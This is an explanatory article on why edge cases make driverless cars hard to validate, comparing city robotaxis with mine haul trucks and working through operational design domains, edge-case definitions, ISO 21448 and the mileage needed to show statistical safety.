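# Edge cases in self-driving, and why mines and warehouses automated first

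## How a driverless vehicle works and where it is allowed to drive

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or other machine that drives itself, with nobody on board to watch the road or take over. Its automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, steers, controls speed and responds to everything else that moves. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers on public streets. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, passed 200 million driverless miles in 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Driverless trucks in open-pit mines are less well known but older. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu had more than 100 of them hauling ore and coal around the clock by the end of 2017, according to its *Autonomous Haulage System* (2018).

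Edge cases, rather than ordinary traffic, are now the main difficulty for driverless vehicles. These are situations for which the system was not adequately prepared, usually because they are rare or combine ordinary things in an unusual way. Why they are hard depends on how the software turns sensor readings into movement and on the limits within which its makers intend it to drive.

### The driving loop

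Suppose a car is turning left on a green light, across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the street it is about to enter. This turn involves every step in the classical sequence that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) sets out.

A driverless car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's cars use cameras to detect colours and street signs, lidar to measure distances with laser light and capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene, and radar to measure speed, which still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. The software compares these readings with a detailed stored map to work out exactly where the car is. It can then identify which lane the car is in, where the stop line is and which traffic light applies.

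Perception then turns the raw readings into a list of things: a green light, a standing pedestrian, one oncoming car 60 metres away at 50 km/h and another 150 metres away at the same speed. Prediction forecasts what each will do over the next several seconds. If both cars hold their speed, the first will reach the junction in a little over four seconds and the second in just under eleven. The pedestrian may stay put or step into the road.

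Planning picks a path and a speed. Suppose the turn takes five seconds. Going at once would put the car in front of the first oncoming vehicle, but the gap behind that vehicle is about six and a half seconds, which is enough. The car therefore plans to wait, let the first vehicle pass, and go if the pedestrian is still on the kerb. Control converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The whole sequence repeats with fresh readings many times before the turn is over, so if the pedestrian steps out halfway through, the next plan stops the car short of the crossing.

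A mistake early in the loop can affect the later stages. Suppose the pedestrian is half hidden behind a signpost and perception detects only the post. Prediction treats the post as stationary, planning finds a path that seems clear, and control follows it accurately. The car heads toward the pedestrian even though every stage after perception worked as intended.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

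A modular system runs each stage as a separate program, and the programs pass results to one another in a fixed format. When something goes wrong, engineers can look for the stage that failed and repair only that one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying the company once used this approach because it was "so much easier to debug".

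The weak points are the hand-overs between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that each module can score well on its own measure while discarding information the next one needs. In the left turn, perception might pass on a box labelled "pedestrian" with a position and a speed of zero, but drop the fact that the person is leaning forward with one foot off the kerb, which a human driver would notice. Hand-written driving rules are a further problem because the range of possible driving situations is, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, effectively unbounded. Engineers can spend years adding rules for rare events and still not finish.

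An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one learned model that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration, or a path to follow. During training, the software measures how far the model's output is from good driving and adjusts every part of the model to shrink the difference. The model develops whatever internal description helps it drive, without being told to represent a pedestrian as a box. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network. Nebot and Berrio Perez say such models, trained on millions of hours of driving, respond sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles in ways that engineers "never explicitly programmed". They also call the operational evidence early, and much of it comes from cars with a human supervisor.

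The two designs have moved towards each other. Guan and colleagues find that many systems labelled end-to-end still contain object lists, road maps and safety filters. They carry the label because their developers train all the parts together to improve the final driving. Waymo's system is a hybrid of this sort. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model, trained as a whole, that also outputs explicit objects and road features which other software can inspect. A separate onboard layer then checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail.

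Waymo presents this as a safety advantage. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo gains from that comparison, but the engineering point seems sound, because a checker needs something explicit to check.

### Driver assistance is a different thing

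Many cars on sale can steer themselves along a motorway, and a few can cross a city with the driver hardly touching the wheel, but they are not driverless. The usual terms for the difference come from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

The automation levels classify features by how they divide driving tasks between the system and the human. At Level 1, the feature controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time, "with or without warning", in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. The older SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE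 levels of driving automation* distinguishes the top three levels. A Level 3 system may ask a human to take over and relies on the human to respond. A Level 4 system can manage without a response, but only within set limits. A Level 5 system would handle every road and condition that a human driver could.

Robotaxis are Level 4 on SAE's scale. Driverless haul trucks have the same division of work between human and machine, but the scale applies only to roads open to the public, so a truck inside a mine has no level.

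An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. The level depends on the role the designers assigned to the human, even if the human doesn't perform it, so a driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the informal label "L2++" for systems that can complete an entire city trip but still need a person to supervise them, however well they drive.

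At Level 2, the human driver must take over when the software meets an edge case it can't handle. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with its highway assistance feature switched on hit work-zone barriers on a Chinese expressway, and its owner died. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, Song, Hu and colleagues list the feature's reliance on rapid human takeover among the causes. A Level 4 vehicle can't rely on a human in that way, so a long record of good supervised driving is only weak evidence that the same software could drive alone.

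### The operational design domain

A Level 4 system is designed to operate only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations mention area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day, and allow for other constraints.

Two examples show how much operational design domains (ODDs) can differ. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers its California robotaxis as of August 2026. *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, by Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punnekkat, gives an ODD for a mine tunnel where driverless and manned machines would share the haulage.

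| | City robotaxi service | Mine haul route |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A mapped service area in California | One 5 km tunnel between the mine and surface storage |
| Road | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks, driveways | A single lane, 6 m wide, for both directions; loose mud or gravel; rock walls; passing places |
| Speed | All speed limits | At most 30 km/h |
| Weather and air | All rain and fog; no driverless trips when snow or ice widely covers the road | −5 to +20 °C inside the tunnel; 60–95% humidity; dust and smoke |
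| Other traffic | No restriction | Monitored machines only; drivers stay inside them |
| Outside the limits | The car reaches a minimal risk condition | A safety controller stops every driverless machine in the zone |

A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place, that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue driving. Waymo's stated operating conditions include all hours of the day and night, but the company reserves the right to narrow them at any time, for instance around particular road features.

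The tunnel is unusually orderly. Open pits, where most of the big driverless trucks work, are less so. When University of Queensland researchers set the scope of a risk assessment for open-pit haulage, they included round-the-clock work in all seasons, with fog, ice, lightning and extreme heat. They also listed other traffic the trucks could meet, including water carts, explosives trucks, light vehicles and people on foot, even unauthorised visitors.

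The most important difference is that a mine operator can change the conditions in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), while a company on public roads can only choose from conditions that already exist. The company can't control who else is there or where the highway department puts its cones. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, tells mine planners to match road surfaces and gradients to the system builder's requirements, and gives stopping work in bad weather as an example of a control.

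Defining an operational design domain (ODD) does not remove the rare events inside it. Song and colleagues write that automated driving typically fails in unusual cases within the ODD, near its edge, or at the point where the vehicle leaves it. One of their examples is a Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi in Chongqing, China, which drove through temporary barriers into a construction pit in August 2025 and injured its passengers. The stored map, the car's perception and the actual closure did not match.

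### Checking that it works

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, for example whether a loaded truck stops within the required distance. Validation gathers evidence that the system is safe enough in the conditions it will meet in use, including those nobody anticipated when writing the specification. A truck can pass verification and fail validation if the specified stopping distance is too long to be safe on a wet ramp.

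A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Safety cases have become central to regulation. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, show that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass/fail tests.

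Learned software is one reason for that emphasis. If a programmer writes a rule that the car's speed must be zero at the stop line when the light is red, a reviewer can read the rule, trace it to a line in the specification and test each condition in it. A neural network consists instead of a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no particular number stands for "give way to pedestrians". There is also no full specification to check the network against, because nobody can define in terms of camera pixels everything that counts as a pedestrian, including one in a costume or one carrying a door. Developers use learning for that reason. If no engineer programmed the construction-zone behaviour that Nebot and Berrio Perez admire, no line of code guarantees that the car will repeat it.

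Some parts of the system can still be checked. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, so a separate program can reject any path that would leave it less room than that. Waymo's onboard checking layer is based on this idea. But such a check is only as accurate as its information about the scene, and Waymo describes its own layer as partly AI-based. Developers have to test the rest by running the system in many situations, which works well for common situations and badly for rare ones.

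### The question

In January 2008 Komatsu put driverless trucks into commercial service with Codelco, the Chilean copper company. According to International Mining, the 20 trucks at Codelco's Gabriela Mistral mine, which can each carry about 290 tonnes, were the world's first haul fleet to run entirely without drivers. Waymo's robotaxis can now interpret a police officer's hand signals, but California barred them from its freeways starting 11 November 2026, and Waymo restricted its freeway service elsewhere (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

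A common explanation is that the mine automated first because it has fewer edge cases, and that narrow applications generally progress faster for the same reason. The two ODDs make that plausible but don't prove it. A mine also has a single operator who controls the road, and a truck that stops there does not block a city street. Companies may also have had a stronger business reason to start in mines. Comparing the ODDs doesn't show how much of the gap comes from edge cases and how much from these other differences.

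## What counts as an edge case

Whether mines have fewer edge cases than city streets depends on what counts as one, and engineers disagree about that. Some use the term for situations that are rare in the world, while others use it for any situation a particular system is unprepared for, however common. A school bus letting children off is a daily sight on American streets, but under the second definition it is an edge case for a robotaxi that drives past instead of stopping.

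### Rare in the world, or missing from the training data

In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that occurs when some value is at an extreme. BSI, the British standards body, stays close to that meaning. *Edge case* (2022), an entry in BSI's vocabulary, defines the term as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", where a scenario is a described driving situation that testers can replay or vary. A gale-force crosswind on an otherwise ordinary bridge crossing would qualify. BSI's first version, from January 2020, covered extreme or rare conditions that challenge what the system can do. By June of that year, BSI had removed the reference to the system, so a situation now qualifies even if no vehicle has trouble with it.

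In everyday use, "edge case" more loosely means a rare situation. Tech Brew (2026) noted that many robotaxi mishaps, including the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, counts something as an edge case if it is missing from a system's training data or under-represented there, however common it is on the road. His examples include heavy parkas in summer, ice cream trucks in winter, and high-visibility vests for a system whose training avoided construction zones.

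*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention for the vehicle to handle it safely. "Rare" here means absent from the design work but frequent enough to cause problems once a full fleet is on the road. On that definition, a situation stops being an edge case when engineers identify and handle it. Koopman, Kane and Black also expected normal design work to pick up any difficult situation that occurs often, but self-driving cars' trouble with school buses suggests that it doesn't always.

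Under BSI's definition, whether something is an edge case depends only on the situation. Under both of Koopman's, it also depends on the system, so the same road can be full of edge cases for one vehicle and routine for another. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) tells the story of a test car that went to Australia and encountered kangaroos. Kangaroos are familiar to Australian drivers, but the car's software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which fails when the animal is in mid-hop.

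Koopman's newer definition also has a weakness. He cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. If a car still fails after its developer has added plenty of examples, a shortage of data no longer explains the failure. It is safer to define edge cases as situations the system isn't adequately prepared for, whether through its training data, hand-written rules, stored maps or overall design.

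### Corner cases, rare events and unfamiliar inputs

BSI defines a corner case as a combination of rare values, such as a gale and a flooded lane, while Koopman, Kane and Black define it as a combination of normal ones, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these four conditions, though all of them together may be rare. If the vehicle copes without special design work, Koopman, Kane and Black call the situation a corner case but not an edge case. It becomes an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and produces a new effect that the system can't manage.

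A car that brakes for any large obstacle needs no special preparation for a rare event like a fallen tree across the road. Rare events still deserve attention because some are severe and ordinary sampling misses them. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by examining a million tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize, the result that matters most to ticket buyers.

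An out-of-distribution input is one that differs statistically from the data a model was trained on. For a model trained only on sunny days, every camera image of rain is out of distribution, though the model may still handle some of those images well. Out-of-distribution inputs are also different from rare ones. Spilled oil on a dry road is rare, but it would eventually appear if a developer collected enough sunny-day data. Rain would never appear in that data, however much the developer collected.

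*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) defines edge cases as statistical outliers that lie on the boundaries of the ODD. It usefully separates rarity from danger by calling a scenario "critical" if it carries a safety risk, whether it is typical or an edge case. The boundary requirement is less convincing, because the robotaxi failures that Song and colleagues list occurred well inside the ODD as well as near its limits, and a road crew can set out cones in the middle of any service area.

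### The four areas of ISO 21448

Much of the industry's formal work on edge cases refers to ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers cases where a vehicle behaves dangerously although nothing in it is broken. A companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed circuit.

ISO (2022) explains such a failure as the result of a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition, which is the feature of a scenario that exposes the weakness. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign on that road led to the mistake. The insufficiency can also be a gap in the specification.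 If the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, the system has no proper way to process that sign.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains what developers must do about the hazardous ones. The examples in this table are illustrative.

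| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a red light on a clear day, which the car handles | Area 2: a type of sign that testers have seen the car mistake for a vehicle |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float nobody thought of, behind which the car would stop anyway | Area 3: a sign that the car would mistake for a vehicle, if it ever met one |

A scenario moves between areas as engineers learn about it. The misread sign starts in area 3. It moves to area 2 when a test car brakes for it, and to area 1 once engineers have improved the recognition software. Developers must evaluate the risk of area 2 explicitly and reduce it by changing the system. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that for area 3, developers must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough.

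The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. One common scenario that kills can pose more risk than a thousand rare ones that scratch paint. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, notes that the standard suggests 16 ways of evaluating the remaining risk but provides no method for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. A company can therefore follow the standard carefully without learning how large its area 3 was initially.

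Hodge and colleagues equate edge cases with area 3. This definition fits kangaroos but not school buses, because Waymo's engineers know about school buses. A bus that the car still passes illegally is in area 2, but Koopman would still call it an edge case. The definition can also include conditions that aren't statistical outliers. Light haze is ordinary weather, but it belongs in area 3 if it makes a car's perception fail and nobody has noticed.

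### Hard examples

Suppose a model's training data contain many dry days and many days of steady rain, but almost nothing in between. Koopman points out that the model may arbitrarily treat a damp road as fully dry or fully wet. If the tyres can slow the car at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road but only 5 on a damp one, a car at 50 km/h that treats the damp road as dry will plan to stop in 14 metres but need 19. Damp roads are common, and dampness is a middling value, so neither the everyday definition nor BSI's would include them, but Koopman's does. He distinguishes this kind of gap, between two well-covered conditions, from ice or a flood, which lie far outside anything in the data. Engineers easily think of ice and floods but are less likely to notice a gap in the middle.

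Suppose a person is standing beside a stop sign with one hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The person, the pole and the sign are all ordinary, and any good training set has thousands of each, but the right response depends on whether the pole is fixed. The car may have to infer that from the person's clothing, from where the base of the pole rests, or from a construction zone that may be out of sight round the corner.

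This example complicates Koopman's definition, because whether a situation is under-represented depends on how finely somebody divides up the data. The worker with the sign is well covered if we count objects, but may hardly appear if we count what the objects mean together. "Missing from training" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides which differences matter, and engineers often don't discover that a difference matters until the car has got it wrong.

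Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones. A system like that may learn that yellow things are road signs. Yellow raincoats are rare on dry days but common on wet ones, so an estimate of their rarity depends on when the data were collected. A single gap in the training data can also cause failures that look unrelated, since a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest become hard to detect for the same reason.

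Construction zones show most clearly how the definitions differ. Any regular driver passes through them, so by the everyday definition they are not edge cases. But *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fleets that collect most research data work in a few cities and capture few such zones. The paper reconstructs 2,201 work-zone scenes from dashcam videos in 17 American cities and tests driving software on them in simulation. The software had trained on a million samples of driving from an instrumented fleet. It also received the exact position of every object, so perception errors could not explain the results.

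On a scale of 0 to 100, replays of the human drivers' routes all scored above 90. Three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33 when the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements. A planner that followed hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. Planners often failed to make the lane changes that the temporary layouts required. These were research planners, not the software in any robotaxi, but the results show that a situation any driver would recognise can still be unfamiliar to a learned system.

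### What the label implies about blame

The definition affects who seems to be at fault. If an edge case is a rare event, calling a crash an edge case suggests bad luck that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Koopman complains that companies too often use the term this way to deflect attention from an embarrassing news story. He also observes that people who have been in the same situation then insist that it can't have been an edge case, and the argument turns to how rare it was instead of why the car failed.

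Under Koopman's definition, calling a situation an edge case does not excuse the developer, because it identifies a gap in the developer's preparation. Koopman treats whether the developer should have closed that gap before anyone got hurt as a separate and legitimate question, and rarity is relevant to it. A developer has a fair defence for not foreseeing an aeroplane on a public road, but a poor one for leaving out construction zones, which are so common.

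Koopman writes that, unless equipment has failed, a driverless car that makes a mistake has "by definition" encountered an edge case. If so, the claim that edge cases cause the remaining mistakes is trivially true, and no evidence could count against it. The comparison with mines would become trivial too, because a mine truck that made fewer mistakes would automatically have fewer edge cases. To avoid this circularity, engineers have to identify edge cases independently of crashes, for instance by comparing a route's conditions with those in the training and test data before the vehicle drives the route.

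### The heavy tail

Even a clear definition doesn't settle how many kinds of edge case there are, and that number determines whether a company can eliminate them by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Risk has a heavy tail when very many kinds of rare event together make up a large share of it.

Imagine two worlds in which, every 1,000 miles, a driverless car meets an event it can't handle. One world has only 10 kinds of these events and the other has 100,000, and within each world all kinds are equally likely. The car's developer drives a million test miles in each world and permanently fixes every kind of failure it sees.

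| | 10 kinds of event | 100,000 kinds of event |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10,000 miles | Once in 100 million miles |
| Events in a million test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | All 10 | About 995 |
| Risk removed by fixing them | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles after which 99% of the risk is gone | About 46,000 | About 460 million |

If a kind of event occurs on average once in *m* miles, the chance of not meeting it in *t* miles is e^(−*t*/*m*). With 10 kinds, *t*/*m* is 100 and the chance of missing any of them is effectively zero. With 100,000 kinds, *t*/*m* is 0.01, so each has a 99% chance of not appearing. The expected number of kinds seen is 100,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or about 995, and the other five or so of the 1,000 events are repeats. Fixing those 995 kinds raises the average distance between unhandled events from 1,000 miles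 to 1,010.

The idea comes from Koopman's 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. In his blog post announcing it, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. His slides from the same year, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, assume a surprise every million miles and a billion miles of testing. With 100 kinds of surprise, the testers see each about ten times. With 100,000, they see only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those increases the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

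Real roads presumably have both common and rare kinds of edge cases. *Coverage Driven Metrics* gives a rule of thumb that the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems. Suppose 10 common kinds cause 90% of the events and 100,000 rare kinds cause the rest. A million miles of testing would remove the common kinds and cut the failure rate tenfold, to about one event in 10,000 miles. The next ten million miles would remove only about 1% of the remaining failures. The company would see rapid progress and then an unexplained halt, so a good early record is a poor guide to how much the same method will eventually improve the system.

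The worked example assumes that events arrive independently, but in practice they may not. Koopman, Kane and Black mention Halloween, when unfamiliar-looking pedestrians appear across a whole city on one evening, and storms that affect every vehicle in an area. Such an event can affect many cars before anyone can fix the first failure. The example also assumes that fixing one kind of failure does not help with any other, and the main disagreement about the tail is about whether that is true.

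### Whether anyone can list the tail

Koopman thinks there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases. The world contains many strange objects and far more combinations of ordinary ones, and the right response can depend on local customs and the time of day. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, makes the same point geometrically, arguing that the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of ways the world can vary, and that fixing one corner doesn't fix the others. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as whether it is raining and whether a bus is present, give more than a million combinations. Koopman also notes that the world keeps changing, so even a complete list would go out of date.

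Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua (2026), writing for the self-driving developer Mobileye, agree in *Driving The Long Tail* that the tail dominates the safety risk and that adding more data is far too slow a remedy. But they call the tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", meaning tools that sort scenes by what is happening in them. Mobileye's tool is an AI agent that examines failures, names the class each seems to belong to, and looks for or generates more examples to check that the failure recurs.

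One example shows why this might work. The agent suggests that a model has trouble recognising a person unless it can see a head, a torso and legs. That hypothesis covers a pedestrian behind a car bonnet, someone in draped clothing and someone cut off by the edge of the picture. If one weakness causes failures in many scenes, the number of scenes matters less than the number of weaknesses.

In the worked example, suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 classes of 1,000 each, and a repair made for a class works for all its members. Each class then turns up about once in 100,000 miles, or about ten times in the million test miles. The chance of missing any given class is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. This makes the world with 100,000 kinds almost as easy as the one with 10.

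The argument therefore depends on how far fixing one case also fixes others. Construction zones are a reason for caution, because they are easy to name as a class and the research planners still failed in them. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to layouts that differ from zone to zone. They also suggest that better coverage of rare layouts would help the learned planners, which is closer to Mobileye's view. The school buses count against that view if Koopman is right that further training did not fix the problem.

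Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume part of their conclusion in their definitions. They define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, and set aside failures that don't recur when the agent looks for similar cases. Some of those failures will come from a single bad video frame, but others could be real edge cases that the agent hasn't named yet. Their post shows that the tool can find and describe classes of failure, but they don't estimate how many remain or how much the failure rate on the road has fallen. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the answer.

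In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because safety doesn't require a complete list of edge cases. Koopman says the useful question is whether developers can catch enough cases for people to accept the risk from the rest. He answers "perhaps", and thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a heavy-tailed curve to rare behaviour by human drivers and automated vehicles. This is evidence about how often drivers behave in extreme ways, but not about how many kinds of rare situation there are or whether a fix for one helps with another.

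A better test would be for a company to publish a fixed list of its known classes of failure, keep driving, and have outsiders sort every later failure into a listed class or a new one. If the 100,000 kinds are separate, only about 1% of the failures that the old software would have had in the next million miles would match a listed kind. If they fall into 100 classes, nearly all would. The outsiders would have to count scenes that the old software would have failed as well as scenes that the repaired software fails, because successful repairs would otherwise make the list look incomplete. They would also have to reject classes as broad as "unexpected object in the road", which could include almost anything.

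The list would need a second check that the repairs work. A repair should lower the failure rate on new scenes of the same class that the developer did not choose or generate. Koopman's proposed measure, the rate at which new surprises appear, would then show whether discovery was slowing. He warns that even a million miles without a new edge case would prove only that finding more had become expensive.

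The same test would work on a mine's haul trucks. If the mine's list stopped growing after a modest distance while the city's kept growing, that would be direct evidence that the mine has the shorter tail. A low accident count would be much weaker evidence, because it could equally reflect lower speeds or fewer people nearby.

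## How many miles of driving would show that a vehicle is safe

A low accident count is weak evidence about how many edge cases remain, but it is direct evidence about harm, so the obvious way to prove a driverless vehicle safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. The distance needed depends mainly on how rare the crashes are, and fatal ones are very rare. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, someone driving 13,000 miles a year would average one death about every 7,000 years.

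### The basic formula

If a vehicle is involved in deaths at an average rate of *r* per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a very small *r*, this is almost equal to e^(−*rn*), the formula that gave the chance of missing a rare kind of event in the heavy-tail example.

Now suppose a company has driven *n* miles without a death and wants to rule out a rate as high as *r*. If the true rate were *r*, such a clean record would turn up with probability e^(−*rn*). Once that probability falls to 5%, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

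*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

With *r* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles.

The 95% is the test's confidence level, not the probability that the vehicle is safe. A vehicle as dangerous as the average human driver would pass by luck one time in twenty. A vehicle with a death rate 20% below the human rate would fail about 91% of the time, because it would have at least one death in 275 million miles.

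A company can allow for some deaths by planning a longer test. If *x* is the number of deaths expected over the test at the human rate, the chance of at most one death is e^(−*x*)(1 + *x*), and the chance of at most two is e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2). Setting each expression equal to 0.05 gives the distances below.

| Deaths allowed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed | Chance that a vehicle with 20% fewer deaths passes | Chance that a vehicle with 80% fewer deaths passes |
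|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 9% | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 11% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 12% | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it stops at 275 million miles with no deaths, but continues to 435 million after one death, it has two chances to pass. A vehicle no better than the average human driver would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing the company to continue to 578 million miles after a second death raises that to 9.4%.

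ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault in the vehicle, has the same formula in an annex. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write it as *τ* = −ln(*α*)/*A*, where *τ* is the distance to drive, *A* is the highest acceptable rate of harm, and *α* is the accepted risk of passing a bad system.

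The standard applies it to automatic emergency braking that might brake for no reason. The acceptable rate is based on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. If they have one every 500,000 miles, the braking system must cover about 1.5 million miles without a false activation. The test is feasible because it counts an event far more common than a death, and cautious because most false activations don't end in a collision.

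One false activation before the end fails the test. Engineers may then have to change the system and start again from zero, depending on how serious it was. The arithmetic also assumes that the test route covers the situations the vehicle will meet in use, so 1.5 million miles on one empty motorway would not count. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten this kind of test and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road driving.

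### What RAND concluded in 2016

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American policy research institute RAND, gives the best-known version of the argument. It calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to meet three standards of proof, separately for deaths, injuries and crashes.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
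|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger because estimating a rate requires many events. The random variation in a count of *x* events is about √*x*, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

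The RAND report gives two figures for the third row, for different chances of success, though people sometimes quote them as if they conflicted. A vehicle that really is 20% safer has a 50% chance of demonstrating it after about 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. The required mileage grows steeply as the improvement shrinks, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

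Kalra and Paddock translated these distances into time by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They also thought their figures optimistic, because the death rate for human drivers, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, is uncertain and changes over time.

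The 11 billion figure applies only to a vehicle that is modestly safer than human drivers. As the first table shows, 578 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that a vehicle with 80% fewer deaths is safer than human drivers. That is about one-twentieth of 11 billion miles, though still a long distance for a test fleet.

### Where the miles came from

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock called the required driving "an impossible proposition" if the aim was to demonstrate performance before consumers used the vehicles. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies as a step towards wider use, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

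Waymo got its miles by releasing its vehicles in stages, and the first stages were small. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless miles grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco. By March 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. RAND's imaginary fleet would need over two months to drive 4 million miles.

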